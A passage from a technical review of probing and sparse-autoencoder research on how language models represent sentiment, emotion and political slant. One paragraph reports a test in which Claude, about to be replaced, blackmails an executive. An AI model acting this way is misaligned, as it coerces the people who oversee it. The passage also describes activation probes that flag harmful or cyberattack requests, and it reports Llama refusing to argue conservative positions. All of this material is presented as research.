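Some of this follows from where the researchers recorded. Because the residual stream is a running total, a probe on it will often improve and then level off, as Tam's did. A head's output contains only what that head contributes, so the signal can be strong in one layer and weak in the next. Tam's probe improved up to layer 14, while Kim and colleagues found strong heads from about layer 14 onwards. These results would be consistent if heads in the middle layers carry political information to the last token and the stream then keeps it. Gurgurov and colleagues' head at layer 30 also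 fits, because a late head can pass on information that has been in the stream for many layers.

Zhang and colleagues probably found neurons mostly in the top layers because of their method. They compared two differently trained versions of a model, and small differences can add up from layer to layer, so a single threshold for all layers would pick out mostly late neurons. The two versions differ most at these neurons when generating text, but a model may detect slant in a text it reads at much earlier layers.

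The prompt also affects probe accuracy. Hu and colleagues ended each statement with "The leaning is", which improved accuracy more than their other changes to the prompt did. They recorded the activation at the last token, where the model was about to complete that sentence, so their probes may have picked up the model's answer as well as its representation of the statement.

The single best layer is also uncertain. The ten best heads in Llama 2 had correlations between 0.837 and 0.854, and one of them was at layer 26. With 552 lawmakers, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.01, so the exact order of the heads is partly luck. Which heads are in the top ten is more informative. Vicuna and Llama-2-7b-chat are separately trained versions of the same original model, and they share four of their top ten heads, while two random sets of ten would share 0.1 on average. Those four heads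 probably carried political information before the two versions were made.

Gurgurov and colleagues found their best head in a later layer than Kim and colleagues did, which is harder to explain because both studies probed heads. The studies used different models, and Kim and colleagues used politicians' names where Gurgurov and colleagues used whole texts. A model might retrieve information about a politician in its middle layers but need more layers to identify the slant of a passage. Running both sets of prompts through the same model would test this explanation. Late heads may also have less effect on what the model writes, since the slant of Llama 2's text hardly changed when Kim and colleagues altered only heads from layer 22 onwards.

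## What probes show about sentiment, emotion and other broad properties

Sentiment is easier to label than political slant, because most readers agree on whether a film review is favourable. Researchers have also studied sentiment inside language models for longer, and they have done more to check whether the models use the information that probes find.

### One neuron in 2017

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network processed text one byte at a time, updating a single list of 4,096 numbers as it went. They fitted a logistic probe to the list as it stood at the end of each review, penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values. Unlike the ridge penalty, this one sets most of the weights to exactly zero, so it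 shows how few neurons a probe needs.

A threshold on the value of a single neuron correctly classified the sentiment of 92.30% of film reviews from IMDB, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 neurons. Holding the neuron at 1 or −1 made the model write mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable reviews. However, a classifier based on words and short phrases had already reached 91.87% on the same test, so the neuron improved accuracy only slightly. Surprisingly, training on prediction alone had put almost all of the model's information about sentiment in one neuron. The training text may be part of the reason, because knowing whether a reviewer is pleased helps to predict much of the review.

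Looking for single neurons is less promising in transformers, because later layers can read the residual stream along any direction, so a property need not line up with one entry. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that their sentiment directions were spread over many entries. Politics seems to be spread out too. Zhang and colleagues linked 4.35% of neurons to slant on all six topics, which would be about 20,000 neurons in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

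### One direction in GPT-2 and Pythia

Tigges and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models, using made-up reviews such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it." They tried five methods. Difference in means and logistic regression used the sentiment labels directly. Two others used no labels. One split the activations into two clusters, and the other took the direction along which the activations varied most. The fifth searched for the direction that most changed the model's answer when the researchers swapped values along it between prompts.

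In GPT-2's first layer, the five directions had cosines of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, and at most 0.02 with a random direction. The directions from difference in means and logistic regression had a cosine of 0.99, compared with a typical 0.30 in the study of written reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B. The template may explain the closer agreement, because it leaves little unrelated variation for a logistic probe to cancel out.

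A direction fitted to adjectives in the first layer might only separate positive words from negative ones, regardless of context. Negation is a good test of this. In 27 examples such as "You never fail", the projection at the negated word changed sign between layers 1 and 10 in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method. So by the later layers, the projection reflected the meaning of the phrase as well as the word.

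The directions worked less well on real reviews than on made-up ones. In a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, swapping the value along the difference-in-means direction reversed the model's answer for 82% of the made-up reviews but only 17% of real ones. Using the direction found by the fifth method raised these figures to 100% and 53.5%.

### Sentiment collects at punctuation

To see where a larger Pythia model stored the information, Tigges and colleagues gave it short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Each story ended with something like "John feels very", and the model had to continue with "excited" or "nervous". They then replaced activations from "John hates parties," with those from "John loves parties,". Replacing the whole phrase reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 75%. Replacing the words but not the commas reduced it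 by 38%, and replacing only the commas reduced it by 37%.

A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have gathered information there from earlier words. Punctuation mattered more when the answer came later. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each phrase, replacing the full stops had 15% more effect than replacing the phrases.

The pattern also held on real film reviews, tested using only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost 76% of its advantage over guessing. Removing random directions changed almost nothing. Removing the sentiment direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the full effect.

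Political slant may collect in the same way. If so, commas and full stops in a speech would be good places to record activations, and a probe that used only the last token might miss much of what the model stored earlier.

### How tone and audience change the picture

The toy reviews all had the same style. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, tested whether the sentiment direction stays the same when the style changes. They had GPT-4o write texts about 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, each with a good and a bad outcome. GPT-4o wrote every version in four tones and for four audiences, which made 3,536 texts. For each event and style, they subtracted the activation for the bad outcome from the activation for the good one, then averaged these differences to get a shared sentiment direction.

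In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference for unseen events had a cosine of 0.95 to 0.98 with that direction, but the direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical single difference.

These results are compatible. Suppose the differences for two events are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their average is (1, 0), so a shared direction exists. But that direction accounts for only 1/5 of each squared length, and removing it leaves 2/√5, or about 89%, of each length.

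Some of the large remainder must come from the different facts and words that good and bad outcomes involve, so it isn't necessarily sentiment. Du and colleagues do show that part of the remainder depends on style. When they assigned each unseen event's remainder to the nearest of four tone averages, accuracy was 11 to 36 percentage points above the 95th percentile for shuffled labels.

They also steered Llama's tone, for instance from formal to casual. In blind comparisons, GPT-4o judged that the steered text matched the target tone better 92.8% of the time, and 98.7% of the steered texts kept the right outcome. But the researchers had averaged each steering direction over good and bad outcomes, so it represents tone itself, not how tone alters sentiment. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can change tone without changing sentiment, but it doesn't test whether the model uses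 the style-dependent part of sentiment.

A researcher could apply the same design to political slant by comparing the left-right difference in angry tweets with the left-right difference in dry reports on the same events. If the two were very different, that would help explain why Tam's tweet probe gave such odd scores to unfinished sentences.

### Emotion

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic ran the largest of these emotion studies, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on, then over all the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. Finally, they removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral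 text.

One test is especially hard to pass by recognising words, because only the dose changes between prompts. A user writes that they feel great after taking some Tylenol (a painkiller) and asks for more, with the dose going from a safe 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg. In the early layers, the "terrified" reading did not clearly differ between these two doses, but in the later layers it was higher for the dangerous one.

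The main direction of variation among the 171 emotion vectors correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (0.81), and the second correlated with ratings of how intense it is (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues give this little weight because they expect that a simple model of word meanings might produce a similar result. The pattern may not appear in every model. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the same approach separated emotions in smaller models but did not order them from pleasant to unpleasant.

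There is strong evidence that Claude uses these directions. In one test scenario, Claude plays a company's email assistant and learns that it is about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to 0%. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant.

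High probe accuracy alone is much less informative for emotions. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports a perfect probe score from the first layer, before the model has done much processing. The researchers had put the emotion in the model's instructions, so the probe may just have detected the instruction. Their steering test is better evidence because it produced the intended emotion in 91% of held-out cases without that instruction. In *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025), probes trained on one source generally worked on other data sets and languages, though steering was weakest in Hindi.

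### Whose emotion, and what else about the user?

A probe for emotion in a conversation needs to distinguish the participants. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which they chose the user's and the assistant's emotions separately. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly at right angles to the first, for the other party's. Neither set was specific to users or assistants, and the pattern was the same in conversations between "Person 1" and "Person 2". A probe for the current speaker's emotion therefore measures the user's emotion during the user's message and the assistant's during the reply.

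These directions track what is relevant at that point in the text, so the researchers also looked for a signal that lasts. They trained a probe on dialogues in which a character has an emotion but may hide it or talk about something else. On a held-out tenth of the data, the probe identified the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

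This is a warning for anyone probing for a user's age or education. People seldom state these traits, and they stay the same throughout a conversation, much like the hidden emotions. A probe trained on generated messages could learn a caricature of each age group, as with generated political statements, so it would need to be accurate on real messages from new people whose ages are known.

Personality labels have a similar problem. For *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, Courtis and Hu (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model write 12,000 status updates with different levels of the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. They then compared updates at the top and bottom of a nine-point scale. Their example of high conscientiousness is a happy remark about a book on time management, while the low one is about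 breaking a diet again, so the two differ in sentiment as well as personality. Including both cheerful and gloomy updates at each level of the trait would separate sentiment from personality.

### Flagging a kind of conversation

AI companies could use probes on whole passages to flag risky conversations. A probe on a chatbot's own activations would need almost no extra compute, whereas checking every conversation with a second model takes a lot.

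McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. The training data was about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o, varied in tone, length, style and language. GPT-4o's first texts contained telltale words, so the researchers filtered out those with the most revealing vocabulary. A classifier that counted words still sorted the training texts with 88.9% accuracy.

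Their best probes used every token in the conversation, while one that used only the last token did consistently poorly. The main design, an attention probe, learns two vectors, q for how much each token matters and v for how high its stakes are:

score = Σ softmax(q·aₛ)(v·aₛ)

Here aₛ is the activation at token s, and the softmax gives each token's weight. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an average AUC of 0.916 over six data sets from other sources, including medical notes and attempts to provoke harmful answers. It far outperformed the word-count classifier on these sets. Prompting the same 70B model to classify the texts worked better, although the paper gives two different averages, 0.929 and 0.970. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test texts, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, but human annotators largely agreed with its labels.

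The probe makes some simple mistakes that its average scores don't show. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not when the researchers deleted "emergency". With the threshold set to flag just 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports the same difficulty with near misses. Its probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that only sounded harmful. The probes' AUC stayed about the same on models that developers had trained further, even though the best direction had turned by up to 35 degrees.

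The wording of the prompt can improve a probe's results. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that asking the model to classify the input improved the detection of malicious prompts on data sets the probe had never seen. Even a request to choose between A and B, with no mention of malice, improved the ranking. Hu and colleagues similarly found that ending each statement with "The leaning is" improved their slant probes. The A/B result suggests that part of their gain might have come from the format alone.

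### Long texts and the cost of a probe

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens fails badly if the important part of the text is short. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training prompts were short, but some test prompts contained a request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. If 100 tokens score 10 and the other 899,900 score 0, the average is about 0.001.

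| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error covers nine kinds of test and counts false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. Taking the highest moving average finds the hidden attacks, but a very long prompt gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm. The attention probe, which first passes each activation through a small neural network, largely avoids both missed attacks and false alarms. In Kramár and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both had lower overall errors than any probe, which doesn't support their claim that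 one of their probes beat all the language models they tested. But the probe cost over 10,000 times less to run. Sending Flash only the 8% of prompts where the probe's score was least certain gave a lower error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

For a political probe, the equivalent of the hidden attack is a single partisan paragraph in a long report. The average score and the highest window score are both valid, but the average would indicate that the report is neutral overall, while the highest would indicate how partisan its strongest passage is.

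The compute savings depend on the model already running for another purpose. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe then needs 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 operations per token, about a million times fewer than the 16 billion for a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier. Even a linear probe on every layer takes little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates about 377,000 operations per token for Google's Gemma 3 27B, assuming 46 layers of 4,096 numbers. With the 62 layers of 5,376 that McKenzie and colleagues list for the same model, the total would be about 667,000, which is still negligible.

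The difference in waiting time is much smaller. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) measured an extra 4 milliseconds for a probe that detects harmful intent, compared with 50 to 90 milliseconds for a separate classifier.

Performance also varies between data sets. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), a small neural network on Llama 3.1 8B's activations had an F1 of 99.1 on one set of harmful prompts but 82.7 and 83.5 on two others. On the second set, two full-size classifiers scored 84.4 and 86.7, and a third scored 71.8.

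### Which properties resemble political slant?

| Property | Quality of labels | Transfer to new data | Evidence that the model uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | good, since readers mostly agree | partial from made-up to real reviews, good across styles | strong: removing the direction cut accuracy from 100% to 62% |
| Emotion | fair, mostly from generated text | good for expressed emotions, poor for hidden ones | strong: steering changed Claude's behaviour |
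| Personality | weak, easily confused with sentiment | unclear | limited |
| High-stakes or harmful conversation | fair, but the definition is vague | good on average, poor on near misses | little, as the probes are built for detection |
| Political slant | mixed: votes, party, ratings or generated text | good from lawmakers to US news outlets, uneven abroad | fair: altering attention heads shifts the slant of the text |

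Sentiment is the property most similar to political slant. Both have two opposite sides, are associated with particular words and build up over a passage. Each also seems to have a direction that is shared across contexts and other parts that depend on the context. The main difference is that "left" and "right" are partly conventions that vary by country, so a slant direction should transfer less well than a sentiment direction.

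Political charge resembles high stakes or emotional intensity in that it varies in strength but has no opposite. The texts that are hard to classify are those that use political vocabulary without being politically charged.

Tigges and colleagues also describe a way to separate the presence of sentiment from its kind. If p is the direction from neutral to positive words and n is the direction from neutral to negative words, then (p + n)/2 represents having any sentiment, and (p − n)/2 represents whether it is positive or negative. The same calculation would work for politics. If left-wing texts differ from neutral ones by (−2, 3) and right-wing texts by (2, 3), half the sum is (0, 3), which is political charge, and half of right minus left is (2, 0), which is slant. The neutral texts would need to be as angry as the partisan ones, or the charge direction would include anger as well.

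## Finding political features with sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a property that someone has labelled. If Llama 3.1 8B had a separate direction for complaints about bureaucracy, a probe trained on party labels would not reveal it. A probe also doesn't show what its own direction consists of. Tam's partisan direction could have the same AUC whether it represents one general property or the sum of many narrower ones, such as talk of voting rights and talk of taxes.

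Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can help with both problems. An SAE is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations without labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Every feature has a fixed direction and a strength that varies with the text.

### How an SAE works

The encoder computes the strengths, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

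z = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

Here h is the activation, z lists the strengths of all the features, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Each row of E is a vector used to compute one feature's strength, and each column of D is a feature's direction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and c and b are learned constants.

In the earlier two-number example, abstractness lay along (1, 0) and political charge along (0.6, 0.8). Suppose an SAE has learned these two directions and a third, (−1, 0), which represents concreteness. The SAE's encoder rows are (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (−1, 0.75), and its constants are zero.

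| Subject | Activation | Abstract | Charged | Concrete | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialism | (2.5, 2) | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | (2.5, 2) |
| Arithmetic | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| Granite | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | (−1, 0) |

For socialism, the decoder computes 1 × (1, 0) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.5, 2). Three features fit into two dimensions because no subject uses all three. The SAE no longer gives arithmetic a false reading for charge, because its encoder reads charge with (0, 1.25) while its decoder writes charge along (0.6, 0.8).

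To learn such a dictionary, the original type of SAE minimises the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

over many activations. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages the SAE from using many features at once. It also makes the strengths too low. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 2 for arithmetic costs 0.4, while a strength of 1.9 costs 0.01 + 0.38 = 0.39, so the SAE does better by understating it.

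A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, instead of using such a penalty. If k were 1 in the example, socialism would keep its charge of 2.5 but lose its abstractness, and the rebuilt activation would be (1.5, 2). A third type, JumpReLU, learns a minimum strength for each feature, so the number of active features can vary between tokens.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that nothing in this training rewards features that people can understand. The features may also divide up a topic in unhelpful ways. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes two common problems, splitting, where several features share one concept, and absorption, where a narrow feature activates in place of a broader one on some texts. For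 example, a general politics feature might stay at zero on texts about abortion because an abortion feature already covers them. A zero on a feature therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

Standard SAEs also treat each token separately, which makes it harder to capture properties of a whole passage. Lamsiyah and colleagues list newer designs that favour features whose strength changes smoothly along a text, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduces "turn-averaged" SAEs for conversations.

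### Finding and labelling the features

With tens of thousands of features, a researcher needs a shortlist. One way is to calculate each feature's average strength in two groups of texts and rank the features by the difference. For political charge, the groups could be the contested political subjects and the matched non-political ones from the 480-text design. Tam used two other rankings, both based on probes. The first ranks features by the dot product of their directions with the probe's direction. The second ranks them by the size of their weights in a new logistic probe fitted to the feature strengths.

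The rankings can differ. A feature that points almost exactly along the partisan direction but is active in only a handful of tweets would rank high by dot product and low by difference in averages. A feature that isn't partisan can also get a large logistic weight if the probe uses it to cancel noise in other features.

The next step, now usually done by a language model, is to read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and write a label for what they share. The label is a hypothesis, and a good test is to give it to someone who has not seen those texts and ask them to predict which new texts will activate the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues regard a label based only on chosen examples as weak evidence. They want the new texts to include near misses and the label to distinguish the feature from similar ones.

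Neuronpedia labels one feature at layer 7 of GPT-2 "phrases related to political news". The feature is active on 2.3% of tokens. Such labels need checking, and one way to check them is to look at the words a feature makes more likely. Neuronpedia lists these words, which it finds by comparing the feature's direction with the model's stored vector for each token. The list for this feature includes "Republicans", "Democrats", "GOP", "Obama" and "bipartisan". Since both parties appear, the feature seems to represent political subject matter or charge, not slant.

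Neuronpedia labels another feature, at layer 2, "terms related to the politicization of various subjects". This feature probably responds to the fragment "politic" and helps to complete the word, rather than detecting political charge. The endings it promotes most include "ized", "ization" and "izing", and it is active on only 0.004% of tokens, or about 126 of the 3.1 million in the website's sample.

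Automatic labels can also be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English text but only 0.64 in French translations, because it responded to the English words more than to the idea. Even when a label passes such tests, steering with the feature may not have the effect the label suggests.

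### What Tam's partisan direction consists of

Tam trained SAEs on activations from the congressional tweets. Each SAE had 32,768 features, eight times the 4,096 numbers in an activation. The first SAEs, trained with the L1 penalty, rebuilt the activations well, but the attempt failed because more than 27,000 features, about 82% of the dictionary, were active on the average tweet. A larger λ might have fixed this, but Tam switched to TopK with k = 64 instead.

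A probe on the 64 active features at layer 18 had a cross-validated AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for a probe on the raw activations, so the SAE kept most but not all of the information about party. By the last layer, both probes were at about 0.94. Tam concludes that partisanship is spread over many directions in the middle layers and concentrated in fewer features later.

That is possible, but the SAE may reconstruct late activations more accurately for reasons unrelated to politics. A probe trained on the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, would show how much information about party the SAE missed at each layer. Repeating the analysis with k = 128 would show whether the gap at layer 18 closes when the SAE can use more features.

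Tam then examined the ten features with the largest logistic weights at layer 18. Five had a clear partisan theme:

| Feature | Theme | Party split in the 30 strongest tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 9036 | attacks on the administration over the IRS, immigration, censorship and energy | 30 Republican |
| 19268 | voting rights and democracy | 30 Democratic |
| 27699, 27872 and 12677 | other coherent themes | 30 to 0, 29 to 1 and 28 to 2 |

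If a feature had nothing to do with party and the tweets were independent, all 30 would come from one party about once in 500 million cases. But tweets by the same person are not independent. A feature that responded only to one senator's favourite slogan would also score 30 out of 30, so the number of different authors matters. The theme of feature 9036, attacking the administration, suggests that the timing of the tweets matters too. The opposition typically makes such attacks, and the Democrats were the opposition for much of the period the tweets cover.

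Another of the ten is the feature, described earlier, that responds to quarrelsome tweets from both parties. Tam attributes its rank to how much its strength varies. Another possible explanation is that it helps the probe cancel noise. If angry tweets activate a Republican feature regardless of the author's party, subtracting a measure of anger makes that Republican feature more useful. Checking the dot product between the quarrelsome-tweet feature and the partisan direction would help distinguish the two explanations.

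The partisan direction seems to be at least partly a sum of narrower themes, as the labels on the data would suggest. This doesn't rule out a general left-right direction too, because a TopK SAE uses its 64 features to reconstruct the activation as accurately as possible, and specific themes may be more useful for that than general ideology. Tam's SAEs were also trained only on politicians' tweets, so they are poorly suited to finding features that separate political writing from other writing.

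### Counting political features in two models

Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used SAEs to compare two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They propose that models differ in "ideological depth", which combines how reliably a model follows instructions to take a political position with how many political features it has. They used 1,000 two-choice questions that Anthropic had created to detect liberal views, setting aside 126 for testing.

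The models first answered as themselves, as a liberal and as a conservative. In each role, they were given no argument, a liberal argument or a conservative argument. Telling a model which side to take had more effect than giving it arguments. Gemma took both sides readily, while Llama often refused to answer as a conservative, especially on contentious social issues.

The researchers then steered both models towards conservative answers. Gemma's answers shifted steadily, and it almost never refused. In Llama, steering mostly increased refusals, which averaged between 5.5% and 10.5% of answers, depending on the method and on whether the prompt included an argument.

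To explain the difference, Kabir and colleagues turned to public SAEs with about 131,000 features each, one for layer 20 of Gemma and one for layer 14 of Llama:

| Features counted | Gemma | Llama | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active anywhere in the 126 test questions | 18,458 | 4,412 | 4.2 |
| Average number active per question | not stated | not stated | 7.3 |
| More often active on the liberal side of the training data | 368 | 157 | 2.3 |
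| Stronger on average on the liberal side | 334 | 167 | 2.0 |

The paper's headline claim is that Gemma has about 7.3 times as many political features. But the first two rows count every feature that was active on any word of the questions, apart from the marker that opens the text, so they would include features for punctuation, grammar and the format of the questions. Gemma's total is 14% of its dictionary, which can hardly all be political. When the researchers counted only features that differed between the two sides, the ratio fell to about two.

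Even that ratio is hard to interpret, because different teams trained the two SAEs in different ways. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, who used the same two collections, Gemma's SAEs use JumpReLU and Llama's use TopK. In a TopK SAE, the number of features active on a token depends on its developers' choice of k. Gemma's collection also includes SAEs of the same size with different average numbers of active features, so choosing a different SAE would change Gemma's count even though the model is the same.

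Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs depend heavily on their training data. They consider the comparison largely controlled because the dictionaries are the same size and their training texts are similar. But SAEs that are alike in both respects can still differ in how many features are active. Counting the features active on recipes or repair manuals would be a simple check. If Gemma's SAE also had seven times as many on those texts, the difference would not be specific to politics.

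In a second test, GPT-4o-mini had to guess the topic from only the features' Neuronpedia labels. It failed to choose any topic in 69% of cases for Llama and 39% for Gemma. When it did choose, it was correct in 13 out of 20 cases for Llama (65%) and 149 out of 212 for Gemma (70%), according to the paper's own tallies. Gemma's labels were informative more often, but that could be because an automatic labeller did a better job on Gemma's SAE.

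The researchers also measured how much individual features could change a model's next-word probabilities. Gemma's strongest feature scored 0.88 and Llama's 0.25, but Llama's average was higher, at 0.018 compared with Gemma's 0.002. The text describes 71 selected features for Gemma, but a single score of 0.88 among 71 would bring the average to at least 0.012. The 0.002 average must therefore come from a larger set, and one feature must account for most of that average.

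In the last experiment, Kabir and colleagues set the 71 features to zero in Gemma and asked the test questions again, with arguments included. Gemma had previously refused or failed to answer at most 3% of the time on any topic. Afterwards, the rate ranged from 1% to 17% across topics. They conclude that a model can refuse because it lacks the political concepts it needs, and that Llama's refusals are a "capability deficit" rather than a safety rule.

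The experiment shows that damaging these features can cause refusals, but not that a loss of political concepts is the cause, because the researchers report no comparison with damaging 71 equally active non-political features. Removing features for sentence structure might also leave Gemma unable to answer. The researchers note that some failures may have come from a general loss of ability. Llama's refusals could still be a result of its safety training, and a difference in behaviour between two models doesn't establish which explanation is right. The finding that Gemma is easier to move than Llama is more secure because it doesn't depend on the SAEs.

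### SAEs compared with plain probes

If SAE features correspond to meaningful properties, a probe that uses a few of them should need less data and make fewer mistakes than one that uses raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, including recognising front-page headlines and happy tweets. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the classes. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best method and then measured its AUC on test data.

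With plenty of training data, an SAE probe scored best on the validation data in only 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test AUC. SAE probes also gave no average advantage when the researchers made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, unbalancing the classes or flipping some of the labels. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

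Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues think the baseline may have been too weak. SAE probes that used all the tokens beat plain last-token probes on 19.6% of tasks. The figure fell to 8.7% when the plain probes could also use all the tokens, through a simple attention probe.

Results on synthetic data are similar. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, so researchers can check exactly what an SAE recovers. Plain probes detected these features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Tam's result at layer 18 fits this pattern.

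Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss another study of Gemma in which SAE classifiers beat last-token probes. They argue that this result can't be fully reconciled with those less favorable to SAEs until someone uses the same model, data and classifier for both. They recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the property is known, and using an SAE when a reusable set of features would help with discovery.

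*Position* (2025) also bases its main argument on discovery, recommending SAEs for finding unknown concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise calls discovery the clearest advantage of SAEs, but warns that bigger dictionaries often reconstruct activations better without becoming more useful. A researcher studying political text could use an SAE to list themes nobody thought to label, and some researchers then use such themes as a topic model.

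SAEs can also reveal mistakes in a data set. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, a feature that mostly responds to punctuation separated ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUC of 0.82. The researchers found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They later found the same flaw with a plain probe, so the SAE was convenient but not essential. Still, a similar check on a set of charged and neutral texts would take little time.

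### Working back from the output

A third way to find a direction is to calculate it from the model's weights. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024), in *Observable Propagation*, begin with a difference in the output, such as how much more likely the model is to write "Democrat" than "Republican". They then calculate which direction in an earlier activation would produce that difference.

For a purely linear step, the calculation is short. If a step turns x into Wx, and n measures the difference in the result, then

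n·(Wx) = (Wᵀn)·x

so Wᵀn is the direction to look for in x. Suppose n = (1, −1) and W has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). Then Wᵀn = (1, −1). For x = (3, 1), Wx is (6, 4), and both sides of the equation equal 2.

An attention head is linear in this sense if the researcher treats the weight it gives each token as fixed. For MLPs and other non-linear parts, Dunefsky and Cohan use the best linear approximation near a typical activation. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives a direction for any chosen path through the model, without the need for labelled texts.

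The method was tested on the names of 40 Democratic and 40 Republican politicians. The score along the calculated direction explained 43% of the variation in the model's preference for "Democrat" over "Republican". Two other directions were fitted to 60 of the names and tested on the remaining 20. The one fitted by regression explained 30% of the variation, and the one from the difference in means explained only 6%. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the calculated direction was tested on all 80 names.

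These figures measure agreement with the model's output, which may not match the politician's real party. The method therefore suits explaining an output, but it would miss political information that the model represents without outputting it. It also ignores how attention heads compute their weights over tokens, and it needs a property that a few output words can represent. "Democrat" and "Republican" work for slant, but political charge has no obvious pair of words.

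### Describing activations in words

Researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in plain English. In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained a model to answer open-ended questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends their method with more varied training to produce models, called activation oracles, that accept any question about an activation. A researcher could ask one directly whether a passage is politically charged.

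Activation oracles' answers are hard to trust. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists invented details and vagueness among the problems. It also notes that an oracle can infer the surrounding text from the activation and base its answer on that text. An oracle that reconstructed a speech about gun control could label it politically charged even if the original model had no representation of political charge.

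Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe activations without being asked questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a short description of it. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. The design resembles an SAE, but it represents the activation as a paragraph of English instead of a list of feature strengths.

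The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

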